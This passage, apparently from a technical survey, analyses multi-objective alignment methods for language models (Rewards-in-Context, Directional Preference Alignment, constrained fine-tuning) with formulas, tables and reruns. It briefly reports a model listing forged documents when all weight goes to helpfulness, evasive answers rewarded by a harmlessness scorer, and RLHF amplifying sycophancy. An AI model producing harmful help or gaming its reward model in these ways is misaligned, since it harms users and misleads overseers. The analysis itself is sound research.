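An objective with at least an equal share of the weight gets its maximum target, and the others get lower targets in proportion to their weights. This rule of thumb is sensible, but it does not follow from the theorem, because the dependence on the weights comes entirely from the choice of $\lambda_i$.

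The last step stretches each $z_i$ over its objective's score range:

$$R_i = r_i^{\min} + z_i\,(r_i^{\max} - r_i^{\min}).$$

This treats $\phi_i$ as linear, as if the obtained score rose at a constant rate with the target across the range.

With weights of (0.2, 0.8) and score ranges from −2 to 2, the linear conversion gives targets of (−1.2, 1.2). For $p = 2$, the vector's length is $\sqrt{0.04 + 0.64} \approx 0.825$, so $\mathbf{z} \approx (0.243, 0.970)$ and the targets are about (−1.03, 1.88). For $p = \infty$, $\mathbf{z} = (0.4, 1)$ and the targets are (−0.4, 2). The table adds three other preference vectors.

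| Weights | Linear | $p = 2$ | $p = \infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (−2, 2) | (−2, 2) | (−2, 2) |
| (0.2, 0.8) | (−1.2, 1.2) | (−1.03, 1.88) | (−0.4, 2) |
| (0.4, 0.6) | (−0.4, 0.4) | (0.22, 1.33) | (1.2, 2) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0.83, 0.83) | (2, 2) |

The last row shows a flaw in the linear conversion. When a user cares equally about both objectives, it sets both targets to 0, which is only the dataset's average after normalisation. The other two formulas set higher targets for both.

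In the first row, all three formulas turn a weight of zero into a request for the worst possible score. In a weighted reward, a weight of zero means the user is indifferent to that objective, so they have no reason to want a bad score. The difference matters for objectives such as harmlessness, because putting all the weight on helpfulness produces a prompt that explicitly requests the most harmful response in the range. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that malicious users could set harmful targets, and they recommend additional checks and filters.

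The experiments use wider ranges than this example. A few extreme responses could stretch a range taken from the dataset, so Yang and colleagues draw 50,000 numbers from a normal distribution and use the largest and smallest, about 4 and −4. With equal weights and $p = \infty$, the target in the prompt is then 4 on both objectives. A normally distributed score exceeds 4 about once in 32,000 responses, and two independent scores both exceed 4 about once in a billion. The model has almost certainly never been trained on such a response, so it has to extrapolate.

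### Results on text and images

Yang and colleagues tested RiC with the $p = \infty$ formula on Llama-2 7B. The assistant task used HH-RLHF with reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humor. The summary task used 14,900 Reddit posts with a faithfulness model and two models of general quality, trained on different human comparisons. Each point on a method's empirical front shows its average scores over 2,000 test prompts for one preference vector. They compared RiC with Rewarded Soups and with multi-objective RLHF, which trained a separate model for each of five preference vectors.

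On the assistant task, RiC's front lay outside those of multi-objective RLHF and Rewarded Soups, both for harmlessness against helpfulness and for humor against helpfulness. Multi-objective RLHF consistently did better than Rewarded Soups, so averaging parameters reduced quality somewhat. RiC also did better than MODPO, which trains one model per preference vector on pairs of responses, without reinforcement learning.

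The advantage was larger for summaries, but part of it may come from the model RiC started from. The original Llama-2 scored well on faithfulness and poorly on general quality. Ordinary fine-tuning on the summaries reversed this, and both reinforcement learning methods started from the fine-tuned model and did not easily recover the lost faithfulness. RiC started from the original model, which Yang and colleagues give as the probable reason for its gain. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of putting scores in the prompt.

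They also trained a model with RiC on harmlessness, helpfulness and humor together. With equal weights, RiC had the most balanced scores, while models trained by RLHF on a single reward did well on that reward and poorly on the others. Over 13 preference vectors, RiC's front was better than that of Rewarded Soups. This experiment used only the offline stage, as did the experiments on humor against helpfulness and on one of the two summary pairs. In a separate test of harmlessness against helpfulness, RiC worked with models of 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the larger models generally scored better.

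RiC looks worse in the printed responses than in the curves. One test user wants to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists forged documents to obtain. With equal weights, it gives generic advice about applying for jobs. With all the weight on harmlessness, it repeatedly says that it does not understand the question, without refusing or giving a warning. The harmlessness reward model evidently scores this kind of evasion highly, and RiC reproduces whatever kind of response earned the requested score.

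Some of the rambling in these examples may come from a flaw in the data preparation. YangRui2015, who maintains the public *RiC* code, reports that later versions add an end-of-text token to the training examples because models often failed to stop. Results from the corrected code may differ from the published ones. Results also differ notably between 8-bit and 16-bit precision, especially on summaries.

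Yang and colleagues also applied RiC to Stable Diffusion v1.5, an image generator with about a billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on roughly 120,000 captioned images scored for beauty and compressibility (how small the compressed file is). These objectives conflict because detail makes an image more attractive but harder to compress. On 1,000 test captions, images became more detailed as weight shifted from compressibility to beauty. RiC could also exceed the original generator on both scores, so the method isn't limited to text output. *ParetoSlider* (2026) also targets image generators, aiming for continuous control over rewards.

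### What the ablations show

Yang and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. The offline stage alone produced a wide front, and the online rounds moved it outwards. Most of that improvement came from training on the new responses. Filtering them added only a little, and the examples carried over from the original dataset made no significant difference to the scores.

The formulas for $p = 2$ and $p = \infty$ gave nearly the same front, and both did better than the linear conversion. Yang and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to the choice of $p$. This is true of the front as a whole but not necessarily of an individual user's place on it. Two formulas can trace the same curve but put a user with weights (0.2, 0.8) at different points along it, and comparing the curves does not show which point has the higher weighted reward for that user.

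RiC did not work well when the two rewards were positively correlated. One test paired two versions of the same general reward model, with a correlation of 0.60, and another paired the length of summaries with the complexity of their language, with a correlation of 0.35. Neither produced a clear front. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model learns the correlation, follows one score and ignores the other. The formula probably contributes, because unequal weights lead to requests for a high score on one objective and a low score on the other. Few examples have that combination when the rewards are correlated. There is also less to gain from trading off correlated rewards, because a response that is best on one is often close to the best on the other.

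### Costs and later reruns

On the assistant task with two objectives, Yang and colleagues measured these training costs on V100 GPUs:

| Method | GPU hours |
|---|---|
| Multi-objective RLHF, five models | 1,477.1 |
| Rewarded Soups, two models | 622.7 |
| RiC, offline stage only | 54.0 |
| RiC, one online round | 103.6 |
| RiC, two online rounds | 153.2 |

Each online round has a fifth as many training steps as the offline stage but takes almost as long, presumably because it also includes generating and scoring 20,000 responses.

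Whether RiC takes less compute than Rewarded Soups depends on the set-up. When Lee and colleagues reran the methods with Llama-2 7B on BeaverTails, RiC took 20.12 GPU hours and Rewarded Soups 18.53. Dataset size probably explains much of the change. In both papers, reinforcement learning makes one pass through the prompts, about 160,000 in HH-RLHF and 30,000 in BeaverTails, while RiC's offline stage always takes 20,000 steps. A smaller dataset therefore shortens training for Rewarded Soups but leaves RiC's training time about the same.

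The quality ranking changed as well. Lee and colleagues compared hypervolumes, the area of score space that a front dominates, where higher is better. RiC had 6.60 and Rewarded Soups 8.79 for harmlessness against helpfulness, and 4.55 and 5.54 for humor against helpfulness. On summaries RiC was ahead, with 1.32 against 0.92. Lee and colleagues point out that prompts are longer in BeaverTails than in HH-RLHF, so more text besides the stated preference influences the response. RiC therefore beat Rewarded Soups on summaries in both papers, but on dialogue in only one.

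In *Meta-Aligner*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) followed the original protocol with newer models, Qwen3-4B for the assistant task and Qwen3-0.6B for summaries. They found RiC volatile. It sometimes reached very high scores, but raising an objective's weight could lower that objective's score. In the trade-off between harmlessness and humor, its results were excellent at weights of 0.5 and 0.6, but the curve then turned inwards. At the far end of the curve, RiC matched their own method on harmlessness but scored well below it on humor.

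The $p = \infty$ formula could produce such a turn. With equal weights, both targets are already at their maximum. Moving more weight to harmlessness can't raise its target, so the only change in the prompt is a lower target for humor. This helps only if giving up humor makes the responses more harmless. Otherwise, the responses are less humorous and no more harmless, so the old point dominates the new one.

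### Ranges, prompts and imitation

Using RiC requires knowing the range of each reward in advance, as Lee and colleagues point out. A range of −4 to 4 describes a normal distribution, and a particular model may not be able to reach either end. Suppose the model's best attainable helpfulness is 1.5. With two objectives and the $p = \infty$ formula, the target passes 1.5 at a weight of 0.34 and keeps rising until the weight reaches 0.5. Between those weights, the user may see no change in helpfulness. If the assumed maximum is too low, the target never reaches the model's best attainable score. Separate ranges also don't show which combinations of rewards are possible. RiC relies on the assumed constraint for that, but the constraint isn't fitted to the model's actual front.

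RiC also uses the same formula for every prompt. A question about the health benefits of yogurt has answers that are both helpful and harmless, while answering the bank teller's question requires choosing between the two. RiC attaches the same target scores to both questions. Yang and colleagues name context-dependent adjustments as the next step. During training, Xu and colleagues use a small network that reads each prompt and proposes weights for it, and they update this network alongside the language model. This gave better fronts than random weights, while weights calculated directly from the reward models' scores did worse than random. After training, however, the user still supplies one preference vector, so the network improves how the model learns to respond to weights but does not adapt the user's request to the question.

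The remaining weakness comes from supervised learning. RiC learns only from responses that people or models have already written. Its training loss has no term that rewards a higher score, so a mediocre response labeled with its mediocre score is as correct a training example as an excellent one.

Reinforcement learning also depends on sampled responses, but it draws new ones after every few updates and directly lowers the probability of those that score badly. RiC samples in one or two large batches and then imitates the responses that pass the filter. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, therefore list RiC as a method without explicit policy improvement. Their alternative keeps the markers and numbers in the prompt, but the numbers are the user's weights and the model is trained with PPO. Because RiC imitates closely, it is also tied to the reward models that supplied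 its labels. Lee and colleagues found that its Pareto front fell well inside those of the reinforcement learning methods when reward models not used in training scored the responses.

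## Directional Preference Alignment and unit vectors in the prompt

Wang and colleagues' Directional Preference Alignment (DPA) puts the user's weights directly into the prompt, without converting them into target scores. Like RiC, it uses supervised fine-tuning, mostly on model-generated responses. RiC labels each response with its scores. DPA instead generates several responses to a question for a given set of weights, keeps the one with the highest weighted reward, and trains the model to produce it when those weights appear in the prompt.

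The weights form a direction, a preference vector $\mathbf{v}$ scaled to length 1. With two objectives, one angle describes it. At 0° the direction is (1, 0), with all the weight on helpfulness. At −45° it is about (0.71, −0.71), so an extra point of verbosity cancels the reward from an extra point of helpfulness. Wang and colleagues use the standard objective for a conditioned model, which is the weighted reward averaged over directions drawn to represent the expected users. They leave out the KL penalty, so only the training procedure keeps the model close to its starting point.

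### A reward model with ten outputs

The scores come from a single reward model. Wang and colleagues took Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, and added a linear layer that turns its last hidden state into ten numbers. Five correspond to the human ratings in HelpSteer, including verbosity. The other five correspond to GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback for overall quality, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Training minimises the squared difference between predicted and recorded ratings, all rescaled to 0–100. Adding a language-modelling loss improved accuracy.

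Fitting ratings also gives the outputs a fixed scale, which a reward model trained on comparisons lacks.

DPA defines helpfulness as the average of four UltraFeedback outputs (all except overall quality) and verbosity as the HelpSteer output. The helpfulness ratings therefore come from GPT-4 and the verbosity ratings from people. All the fine-tuning prompts come from UltraFeedback, which has no verbosity ratings, so the reward model has to rely on what it learned about verbosity from HelpSteer.

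In the reward model's card, Wang, the paper's first author, gives an example response that is just a list of synonyms for "beautiful". The model predicts a verbosity of 35.9, or 1.3 on HelpSteer's scale of 0 to 4, where the human rating was 2. It predicts a HelpSteer helpfulness of 2.9, and the human rating was 3. The four UltraFeedback outputs average 57.6, so DPA would treat this response as the point (57.6, 35.9).

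Other researchers have reused the reward model as a scorer. For example, *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Erdogan, 2026) does this, but sets the trade-off in the model's parameters instead of the prompt.

### Sampling, selecting and fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues chose rejection sampling fine-tuning, which Meta had used for Llama 2, because they considered PPO unstable, hard to tune and demanding on memory. From the second iteration on, each iteration has three steps:

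1. For each prompt, the procedure draws five directions at random, and the current model writes 16 responses for each one.
2. The reward model scores the responses. For each direction, the one with the highest weighted reward stays and the other 15 go.
3. Supervised fine-tuning on the winners, with the direction in the system prompt, produces the next model. About 15% of the training data are original UltraFeedback responses, which help the model keep abilities that it might otherwise lose.

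Suppose three responses to a question have helpfulness and verbosity scores of (70, 60) for A, (62, 40) for B and (50, 20) for C. The table shows their weighted rewards in three directions.

| Direction | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 70.0 | 62.0 | 50.0 | A |
| (0.90, −0.44) | 36.6 | 38.2 | 36.2 | B |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 20.0 | 25.6 | 28.0 | C |

The ratio of the two weights sets how many points of helpfulness it is worth giving up to avoid one point of verbosity. At (0.8, −0.6), it is 0.75. Going from A to B lowers helpfulness by 8 points and verbosity by 20, a loss of 0.4 points of helpfulness per point of verbosity avoided. Going from B to C loses 0.6 per point. So A scores highest when the ratio is below 0.4, B when it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and C when it is above 0.6. These boundaries correspond to angles of about −22° and −31°.

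For this question, every angle between 0° and −22° has the same training response. Single responses change in jumps, but the boundaries differ between questions, so average scores can still change smoothly with the angle.

The best of 16 responses scores well above average, by about 1.8 standard deviations if the weighted rewards are normally distributed. The next model learns to write responses closer to that level, and its own best of 16 can be better still. Each iteration takes only responses from the previous model and starts training from the same supervised fine-tuned checkpoint, which limits how far the parameters can drift.

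Wang and colleagues also split the UltraFeedback prompts into two halves and alternated between them. The model that writes the responses has therefore never trained on the prompts it answers, so it can't repeat memorised text.

The first iteration needs a different source of responses, because the starting checkpoint hasn't been trained on directions and would generate much the same text for all of them. Wang and colleagues trained a SteerLM-style model, which takes requested scores as input, on half of the data. They then used it to generate 80 responses to each prompt in the other half, for a range of requested helpfulness and verbosity scores. Although DPA uses target scores at this stage, the finished model doesn't accept them.

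Later iterations also generate 80 responses per prompt and keep five. With around 32,000 prompts in each half, each iteration generates about 2.6 million responses, of which about 160,000 enter the training data. Wang and colleagues ran four iterations and reported that training took about 60 GPU hours per iteration on A6000 cards.

### The direction as a line of text

The direction goes in the system prompt, an instruction that comes before the user's question. The released model, DPA-v1-Mistral-7B, takes weights multiplied by 100 and rounded to whole numbers. At −15°, Wang's template in the model card produces the line "Your response should maximize weighted rating = helpfulness*97 + verbosity*-26". This line follows an instruction to be helpful, respectful, honest and harmless.

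The model has learned from the training examples which kinds of responses go with which numbers in the line. It can't calculate the rating because it has no access to the reward model while it writes, even though the line looks like an instruction to do so.

Two published summaries of *Romeo and Juliet* show how much the numbers in the prompt can change the output. At −15°, the released model wrote five paragraphs, which included the play's date, source and later adaptations. At (0.8, −0.6), or about −37°, the model in the paper wrote two sentences totaling 140 characters. Wang and colleagues' comparison model, which has no preference input, wrote 869 characters. These are single samples, and the two DPA requests were worded slightly differently.

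### Why the verbosity weight is zero or negative

During training, the angle comes from a uniform distribution between −45° and 0°, so the helpfulness weight lies between 0.71 and 1. The verbosity weight lies between −0.71 and 0, which means that no training example includes a preference for more verbosity.

Wang and colleagues argue that such examples are unnecessary because helpfulness and verbosity scores rise together, so a model trained for helpfulness alone already tends to write longer responses. They cite earlier findings that 77% of ChatGPT's answers in one evaluation were verbose, and that repeated preference training made one model's responses 2.5 times as long. Users need a way to counter this tendency, which they can do by giving verbosity a negative weight.

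The lower limit of −45° ensures that a point of brevity never counts for more than a point of helpfulness. At −90°, the direction would be (0, −1), and the best response would be the least verbose one regardless of its content.

This choice leaves out users who want length for its own sake, such as a student who wants every step of a proof written out. The nearest setting is (1, 0), which produces long responses only to the extent that the reward model scores longer responses as more helpful.

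### Results on Mistral-7B

For the main test, DPA answered 2,000 held-out UltraFeedback prompts in ten directions, with two responses per prompt and direction. Wang and colleagues compared it with three other models:

- The supervised fine-tuned checkpoint that DPA starts from.
- Zephyr-β, which starts from the same checkpoint and trains on UltraFeedback with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.
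- A SteerLM model that they trained on UltraFeedback themselves.

After one iteration, DPA's front dominated all three, with higher helpfulness at the same level of verbosity. Each further iteration moved the whole front outwards. Zephyr-β has no preference input, so it contributes only one point.

The reward model used for scoring in this test also selected DPA's training responses. DPO never trained against that model, so some of DPA's lead must come from learning to produce responses that this particular model scores highly. DPA also used more training information than the shared dataset suggests, since it received HelpSteer's verbosity ratings through the reward model, which selected its training responses from 80 candidates per prompt.

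AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a different judge, GPT-4 Turbo, which compares a model's responses to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's own answers. The score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins. All the models scored between roughly 5% and 12%. DPA still did better than SteerLM, but it no longer had a clear lead over DPO, and the two scored about the same.

Wang and colleagues suggest that their reward model and GPT-4 Turbo rate responses differently, so fitting one closely does not guarantee a good result with the other. This is plausible, and somewhat sobering, because the two judges are closely related: GPT-4 also supplied the UltraFeedback ratings behind the helpfulness score. They still differed enough to remove most of the advantage.

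The benchmark's judge is not given the direction the user requested, and it gives no credit for being brief on request. Wang and colleagues note that judges of this kind tend to favour longer answers, so a DPA model can lose comparisons because it correctly shortened its responses. The result is a fair check on general quality, but only the response lengths in it are evidence about user control.

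### A third objective

Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure on Gemma-2B, a smaller open model, with harmlessness as a third objective. They added safety labels from BeaverTails to the reward model's training data and ran three iterations, always weighting helpfulness more than harmlessness. They then used a separate reward model to compare the resulting model's responses with those of a DPO-trained Gemma-2B on prompts from RewardBench, a collection of 23 datasets. The table gives DPA's win rates for some of the directions, all with a verbosity weight of zero.

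| Helpfulness weight | Harmlessness weight | Chat | Hard chat | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 46.8% | 48.2% | 46.6% | 66.7% |
| 0.97 | 0.26 | 45.9% | 47.6% | 46.0% | 65.8% |
| 0.87 | 0.50 | 46.2% | 51.5% | 44.8% | 65.6% |
| 0.79 | 0.61 | 44.6% | 49.6% | 44.6% | 67.2% |
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 56.2% | 58.1% | 49.9% | 63.9% |

Wang and colleagues correctly conclude that some directions match or beat DPO, but the table is weak evidence of control. The safety win rate barely moves as the harmlessness weight rises from 0 to 0.61, and it is lowest at the largest weight. The biggest change is in chat, where the win rate rises by more than 11 points over the last step. The scorer is a general reward model that may not measure harmlessness well, so the responses may have changed in ways its scores don't reflect. But this is the paper's only experiment with more than two objectives,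 and it doesn't show that the third weight has the intended effect.

### A missing minus sign

According to the paper, the ten directions in the main test run from (1, 0) to (0.71, +0.71). A positive second component would reward verbosity, and every direction except the first would lie outside the training range. The positive sign appears in both the preprint and the conference version.

The positive verbosity weight is almost certainly a misprint. The paper's diagram of the method also shows a verbosity weight of +0.6, next to responses with scores of (57, 51) and (69, 62) and weighted rewards of 15 and 18. Those rewards require a minus sign: $0.8 \times 57 - 0.6 \times 51 = 15$ and $0.8 \times 69 - 0.6 \times 62 = 18$. With a plus sign they would be about 76 and 92. The example in the paper's introduction uses (0.8, −0.6), and the model card's example uses an angle of −15°.

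The released documentation makes the mistake easy to repeat. In the model card, Wang suggests helpfulness weights from 71 to 100 and requires the squares of the two scaled weights to add up to 1. That rule fixes the size of the verbosity weight but not its sign, so a helpfulness weight of 80 allows either −60 or +60. RLHFlow's *Directional Preference Alignment* (2024), the project's code page, lists (0, 1) as an example direction, which puts all the weight on verbosity and is 90° away from the nearest direction in training.

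*Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested the released model at positive angles from 10° to 45°. It compared two ways of choosing one response out of five. The first generates all five in the requested direction, and the second generates one in each of five directions within 30° of it. Both keep the response with the highest weighted reward for the original request. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the response from the neighbouring directions. The last column is for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was not trained on directions.

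| Requested angle | DPA, UltraFeedback | DPA, HelpSteer2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 55.1% | 54.9% | 52.1% |
| 20° | 53.4% | 57.8% | 58.9% |
| 30° | 59.3% | 61.3% | 66.7% |
| 45° | 69.1% | 68.8% | 94.3% |

Human raters on HelpSteer2 prompts agreed about the trend for DPA, preferring the neighbouring directions 50.6% of the time at 20° and 72.1% at 45°. At 45°, the effect was smaller with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, which preferred the neighbouring directions 57.6% of the time on UltraFeedback and 60.9% on HelpSteer2.

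Mao and colleagues interpret this as a model getting worse as requests move away from its training data. That makes sense for DPA, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the largest gain was in a model that has no training range for requests to fall outside.

The scoring may also contain an error. Mao and colleagues describe taking the reward model's sixth output as verbosity, but the model's card lists verbosity fifth and UltraFeedback's overall quality sixth. The confusion may come from the reward model's input text, which lists six qualities and puts verbosity last. If their code matches their description, both methods selected responses for quality rather than length. The neighbouring directions may then have won by producing better answers, whether or not those answers were as verbose as the user asked.

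### Can a request be impossible?

Wang and colleagues' main argument for directions is that a target score may be impossible to achieve. Their example is a SteerLM user who asks for a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. A summary that short and that helpful may not exist, in which case the model has no correct response to give and its output may be uncontrolled. A direction avoids this problem because at least one possible response always has the highest weighted reward.

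The Bayes formula for return-conditioned models divides by the probability that a response to the prompt gets the requested score. If no response gets that score, the probability is zero and the formula leaves the model's behaviour undefined. A trained network will still produce something, but its output depends on how it generalises from other prompts and scores.

Unlike a direction, a target also doesn't specify which score the user would give up first. Suppose A, B and C from the earlier example are the only possible responses, and a user asks for a helpfulness of 70 and a verbosity of 20. None of them matches this target. C is the closest by ordinary distance, but a user who cares mainly about helpfulness would prefer A.

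The argument is sound, but it shows only that a best response exists, not that the model will find it. In the Gemma-2B experiment, for example, each direction had a best response to every prompt, but putting more weight on harmlessness did not raise the safety win rate. Wang and colleagues credit DPA with a "feasibility guarantee" in their comparison table, where ordinary PPO and DPO also have it, because nobody can ask them for an impossible score.

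Some of SteerLM's trouble also comes from its training rather than its use of scores. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* (2024) acknowledges that the original method does not explicitly make responses match the requested values. Its remedy, SteerLM 2.0, samples several responses from the trained model, uses a reward model to work out how likely each one should be given the requested values, and trains the model towards those probabilities. This helps when the model misses scores it could reach, but not when no response has the requested scores.

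RiC instead uses a formula to set the targets, so users don't have to choose them. The formula is meant to set targets near the Pareto front, but a particular prompt may not allow them. With equal weights the targets are almost always out of reach, yet Yang and colleagues obtained good fronts, so an impossible target is apparently not always harmful. If both targets are very high, the model can respond by making each reward as high as possible, which is close to what a direction expresses.

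The same choice arises in molecule design, where *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a thesis, compares preference weights with explicit goals. Goals state the user's intention more exactly, but some are infeasible, and a model given an infeasible goal returns molecules of little interest. The number of infeasible goals probably grows with the number of objectives. The thesis proposes keeping a table of which goals seem feasible and rarely sampling the others during training, which recovers most of the lost efficiency. A language model would need a more elaborate method, because feasibility changes with every question.

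Wang and colleagues' experiments do not establish whether directions in the prompt work better than target scores. For each of five verbosity values, they set SteerLM's target helpfulness to the highest score found with that value anywhere in UltraFeedback. A score that one response reached on one prompt may well be unattainable on most others, so these targets put SteerLM at a disadvantage. SteerLM also trained only on existing responses, while DPA had four iterations of generating and selecting new ones. A clean test would be to train two models on the same responses, one with target scores in the prompt and the other with directions.

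### Caps and minimum standards

Like any preference vector, a direction sets an exchange rate between rewards and cannot express a fixed requirement, such as "no more than 100 words" or "never below a certain quality". Suppose a user wants a verbosity of at most 40. For the question with responses A, B and C, the direction (0.90, −0.44) happens to select B, the most helpful response within the limit. For another question, the possible responses might have helpfulness and verbosity scores of (80, 70), (75, 50) and (60, 38). Their weighted rewards in the same direction are 41.2, 45.5 and 37.3, so the second response is selected, even though its verbosity exceeds the limit by 10 points.

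Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *L3Ms*, share Hayes and colleagues' objection to adjusting weights by trial and error. They propose stating the requirements directly and training the model to do its task as well as possible within them:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell_\theta(y\mid x)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[r_i(x,y)\right] \ge b_i \;\text{ for every } i,$$

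where $\ell_\theta$ is the supervised fine-tuning loss and $b_i$ is the minimum average score on objective $i$.

A constraint behaves differently from a weight once the model meets it. A negative weight on verbosity keeps pushing for shorter responses however short they already are, while a satisfied limit on length has no further effect. Dhillon and colleagues achieve this with a penalty whose strength depends on how much room is left. If the average score exceeds its minimum by $s$, the pressure to raise it further is proportional to

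$$\frac{\mu}{\max(s, \mu^2)}.$$

With $\mu = 0.1$, the pressure is 0.1 when the model meets the requirement with one point to spare, 1 when it has a tenth of a point to spare, and 10 when it misses the requirement. Training gradually lowers $\mu$, so the pressure from satisfied constraints fades while the pressure from violated ones grows.

In the printed examples, a model with a length limit only names the four types of biological macromolecule, while one trained to write at length adds a clause about what each type does. The limits apply to averages, so a single response can still exceed them. They are set during training, so a user who wants a different limit needs a different model.

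## What the length, sign and scale of a preference vector do

DPA scales every preference vector to length 1, while most other methods use weights that are zero or positive and add up to 1. If training only selects the response with the highest weighted reward, only the vector's direction matters. This is true of DPA, which keeps the best of 16 responses and has no KL penalty. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking, so (0.8, −0.6) and (8, −6) lead to the same response. Adding a constant to one of the rewards doesn't change the ranking either, because every response's weighted reward changes by the same amount.

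A KL penalty changes this, because the weighted reward then competes with a second term that doesn't grow with the weights.

### Length sets the strength

For a single prompt, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the starting model's probability of response $y$. Training looks for the probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{r}(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

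subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint, setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

$$\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{r}(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0,$$

and solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi_{\mathbf{w}}(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{r}(y)/\beta}}{Z(\mathbf{w})},$$

where $Z(\mathbf{w})$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has this derivation for a single reward, and Lee and colleagues state the result for a weighted one. The formula is much older than language models. Physicists call it the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers on language models largely rediscovered what control theorists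 had worked out by 2007.

The weights and $\beta$ appear only as the ratio $\mathbf{w}/\beta$, so doubling every weight has the same effect as halving the penalty $\beta$. The vector's direction sets which qualities the model favours, and its length sets how far the model moves from the starting model to get them. A vector of zeros gives back the starting model. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) includes a proof that the KL divergence from the starting model never falls as the strength increases.

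Both conventions constrain the vector's length, so users cannot set the strength themselves. When the weights add up to 1, the length, and therefore the strength, still depends on how the weights are divided. The vector (1, 0) has length 1, (0.5, 0.5) has length 0.71, and four equal weights have length 0.5.

Scaling preference vectors to length 1 doesn't equalise their effect, which depends on how much the weighted reward varies between responses. For two rewards with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the weighted reward is $w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2\rho w_1 w_2$. Lee and colleagues measured a rank correlation of −0.65 between helpfulness and harmlessness on HH-RLHF. If the ordinary correlation is about the same, the weighted reward has a standard deviation of 1 for (1, 0), 0.42 for (0.5, 0.5) and 0.59 for (0.71, 0.71). Whether the weights sum to 1 or the vector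 has length 1, a request for balance moves the model less than a request for one extreme, because the two rewards largely cancel out.

Lee and colleagues point out a related problem with training on many preference vectors at once. In a separate run on one reward, that reward has a weight of 1, but when a conditioned model trains on $k$ rewards whose weights add up to 1, each has an average weight of only $1/k$. A model that ignored the stated preference would therefore respond to each reward only $1/k$ as strongly, and dividing $\beta$ by $k$ would correct this. Lee and colleagues lowered $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.1 for two rewards and to 0.067 for three, and obtained better fronts. They take this as a sign that their model had not fully learned to use the preference, but these runs also allowed more total drift from the starting model, which may explain part of the gain.

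### Negative weights

A negative weight on a reward makes responses that score high on it less likely. If weights can't be negative, the developer has to reverse the reward before training to get this effect, for example by scoring brevity instead of verbosity. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 also rules out some preferences with negative weights. The entries of (1, −1) add up to 0, so no multiple of that vector adds up to 1. The entries of (0.5, −0.6) add up to −0.1, and dividing by that sum would reverse both signs. Any vector other than zero can be scaled to length 1 without changing its direction, which is why DPA can use (0.8, −0.6).

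### Why helpful answers get longer

A quality with a weight of zero can still change when other weights do. Let $J_i(\mathbf{w})$ be the average score on objective $i$ under $\pi_{\mathbf{w}}$. Differentiating the logarithm of the formula for $\pi_{\mathbf{w}}$ gives

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_{\mathbf{w}}(y)}{\partial w_j} = \frac{r_j(y) - J_j(\mathbf{w})}{\beta}.$$

A response therefore becomes more likely if it scores above average on objective $j$, and less likely if it scores below average. The effect on objective $i$ is

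$$\frac{\partial J_i}{\partial w_j} = \sum_y \pi_{\mathbf{w}}(y)\, r_i(y)\,\frac{r_j(y) - J_j(\mathbf{w})}{\beta} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r_i, r_j)}{\beta}.$$

The covariance is taken over the current model's responses to the same prompt. When $i = j$, it is a variance, which cannot be negative, so raising one objective's weight while holding the others fixed never lowers that objective's average reward.

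Suppose half of the starting model's answers to a question are helpful. Half of all its answers are long, including four in five of the helpful ones. Each answer scores 1 or 0 for helpfulness and 1 or 0 for length, and $\beta = 1$. The table shows the share of each kind of answer for three preference vectors, each written with the weight on helpfulness first.

| Answer | Starting model | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, −0.57) |
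|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, long | 40% | 58.5% | 70.5% | 45.8% |
| Helpful, short | 10% | 14.6% | 17.6% | 20.2% |
| Unhelpful, long | 10% | 5.4% | 2.4% | 4.2% |
| Unhelpful, short | 40% | 21.5% | 9.5% | 29.8% |
| **All helpful** | 50% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 66.0% |
| **All long** | 50% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 50.0% |

With the vector (1, 0), which gives length no weight, the share of long answers still rises from 50% to about 64%. The covariance between helpfulness and length in the starting model is 0.15, which gives a predicted share of 65%. Doubling the weight on helpfulness raises the share to 73%. Increasing that weight further can never raise it above 80%, because the formula multiplies the probabilities of short and long helpful answers by the same factor, so 80% of helpful answers remain long.

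Keeping answers at their original length requires a weight of −0.57 on length, and the share of helpful answers then rises only to 66%. This supports Wang and colleagues' decision to train DPA only with zero or negative weights on verbosity.

The same thing happens to qualities that no reward measures. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that the total change in the average of any feature $g$ is

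$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\, e^{\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{r}/\beta}\right)}{Z(\mathbf{w})},$$

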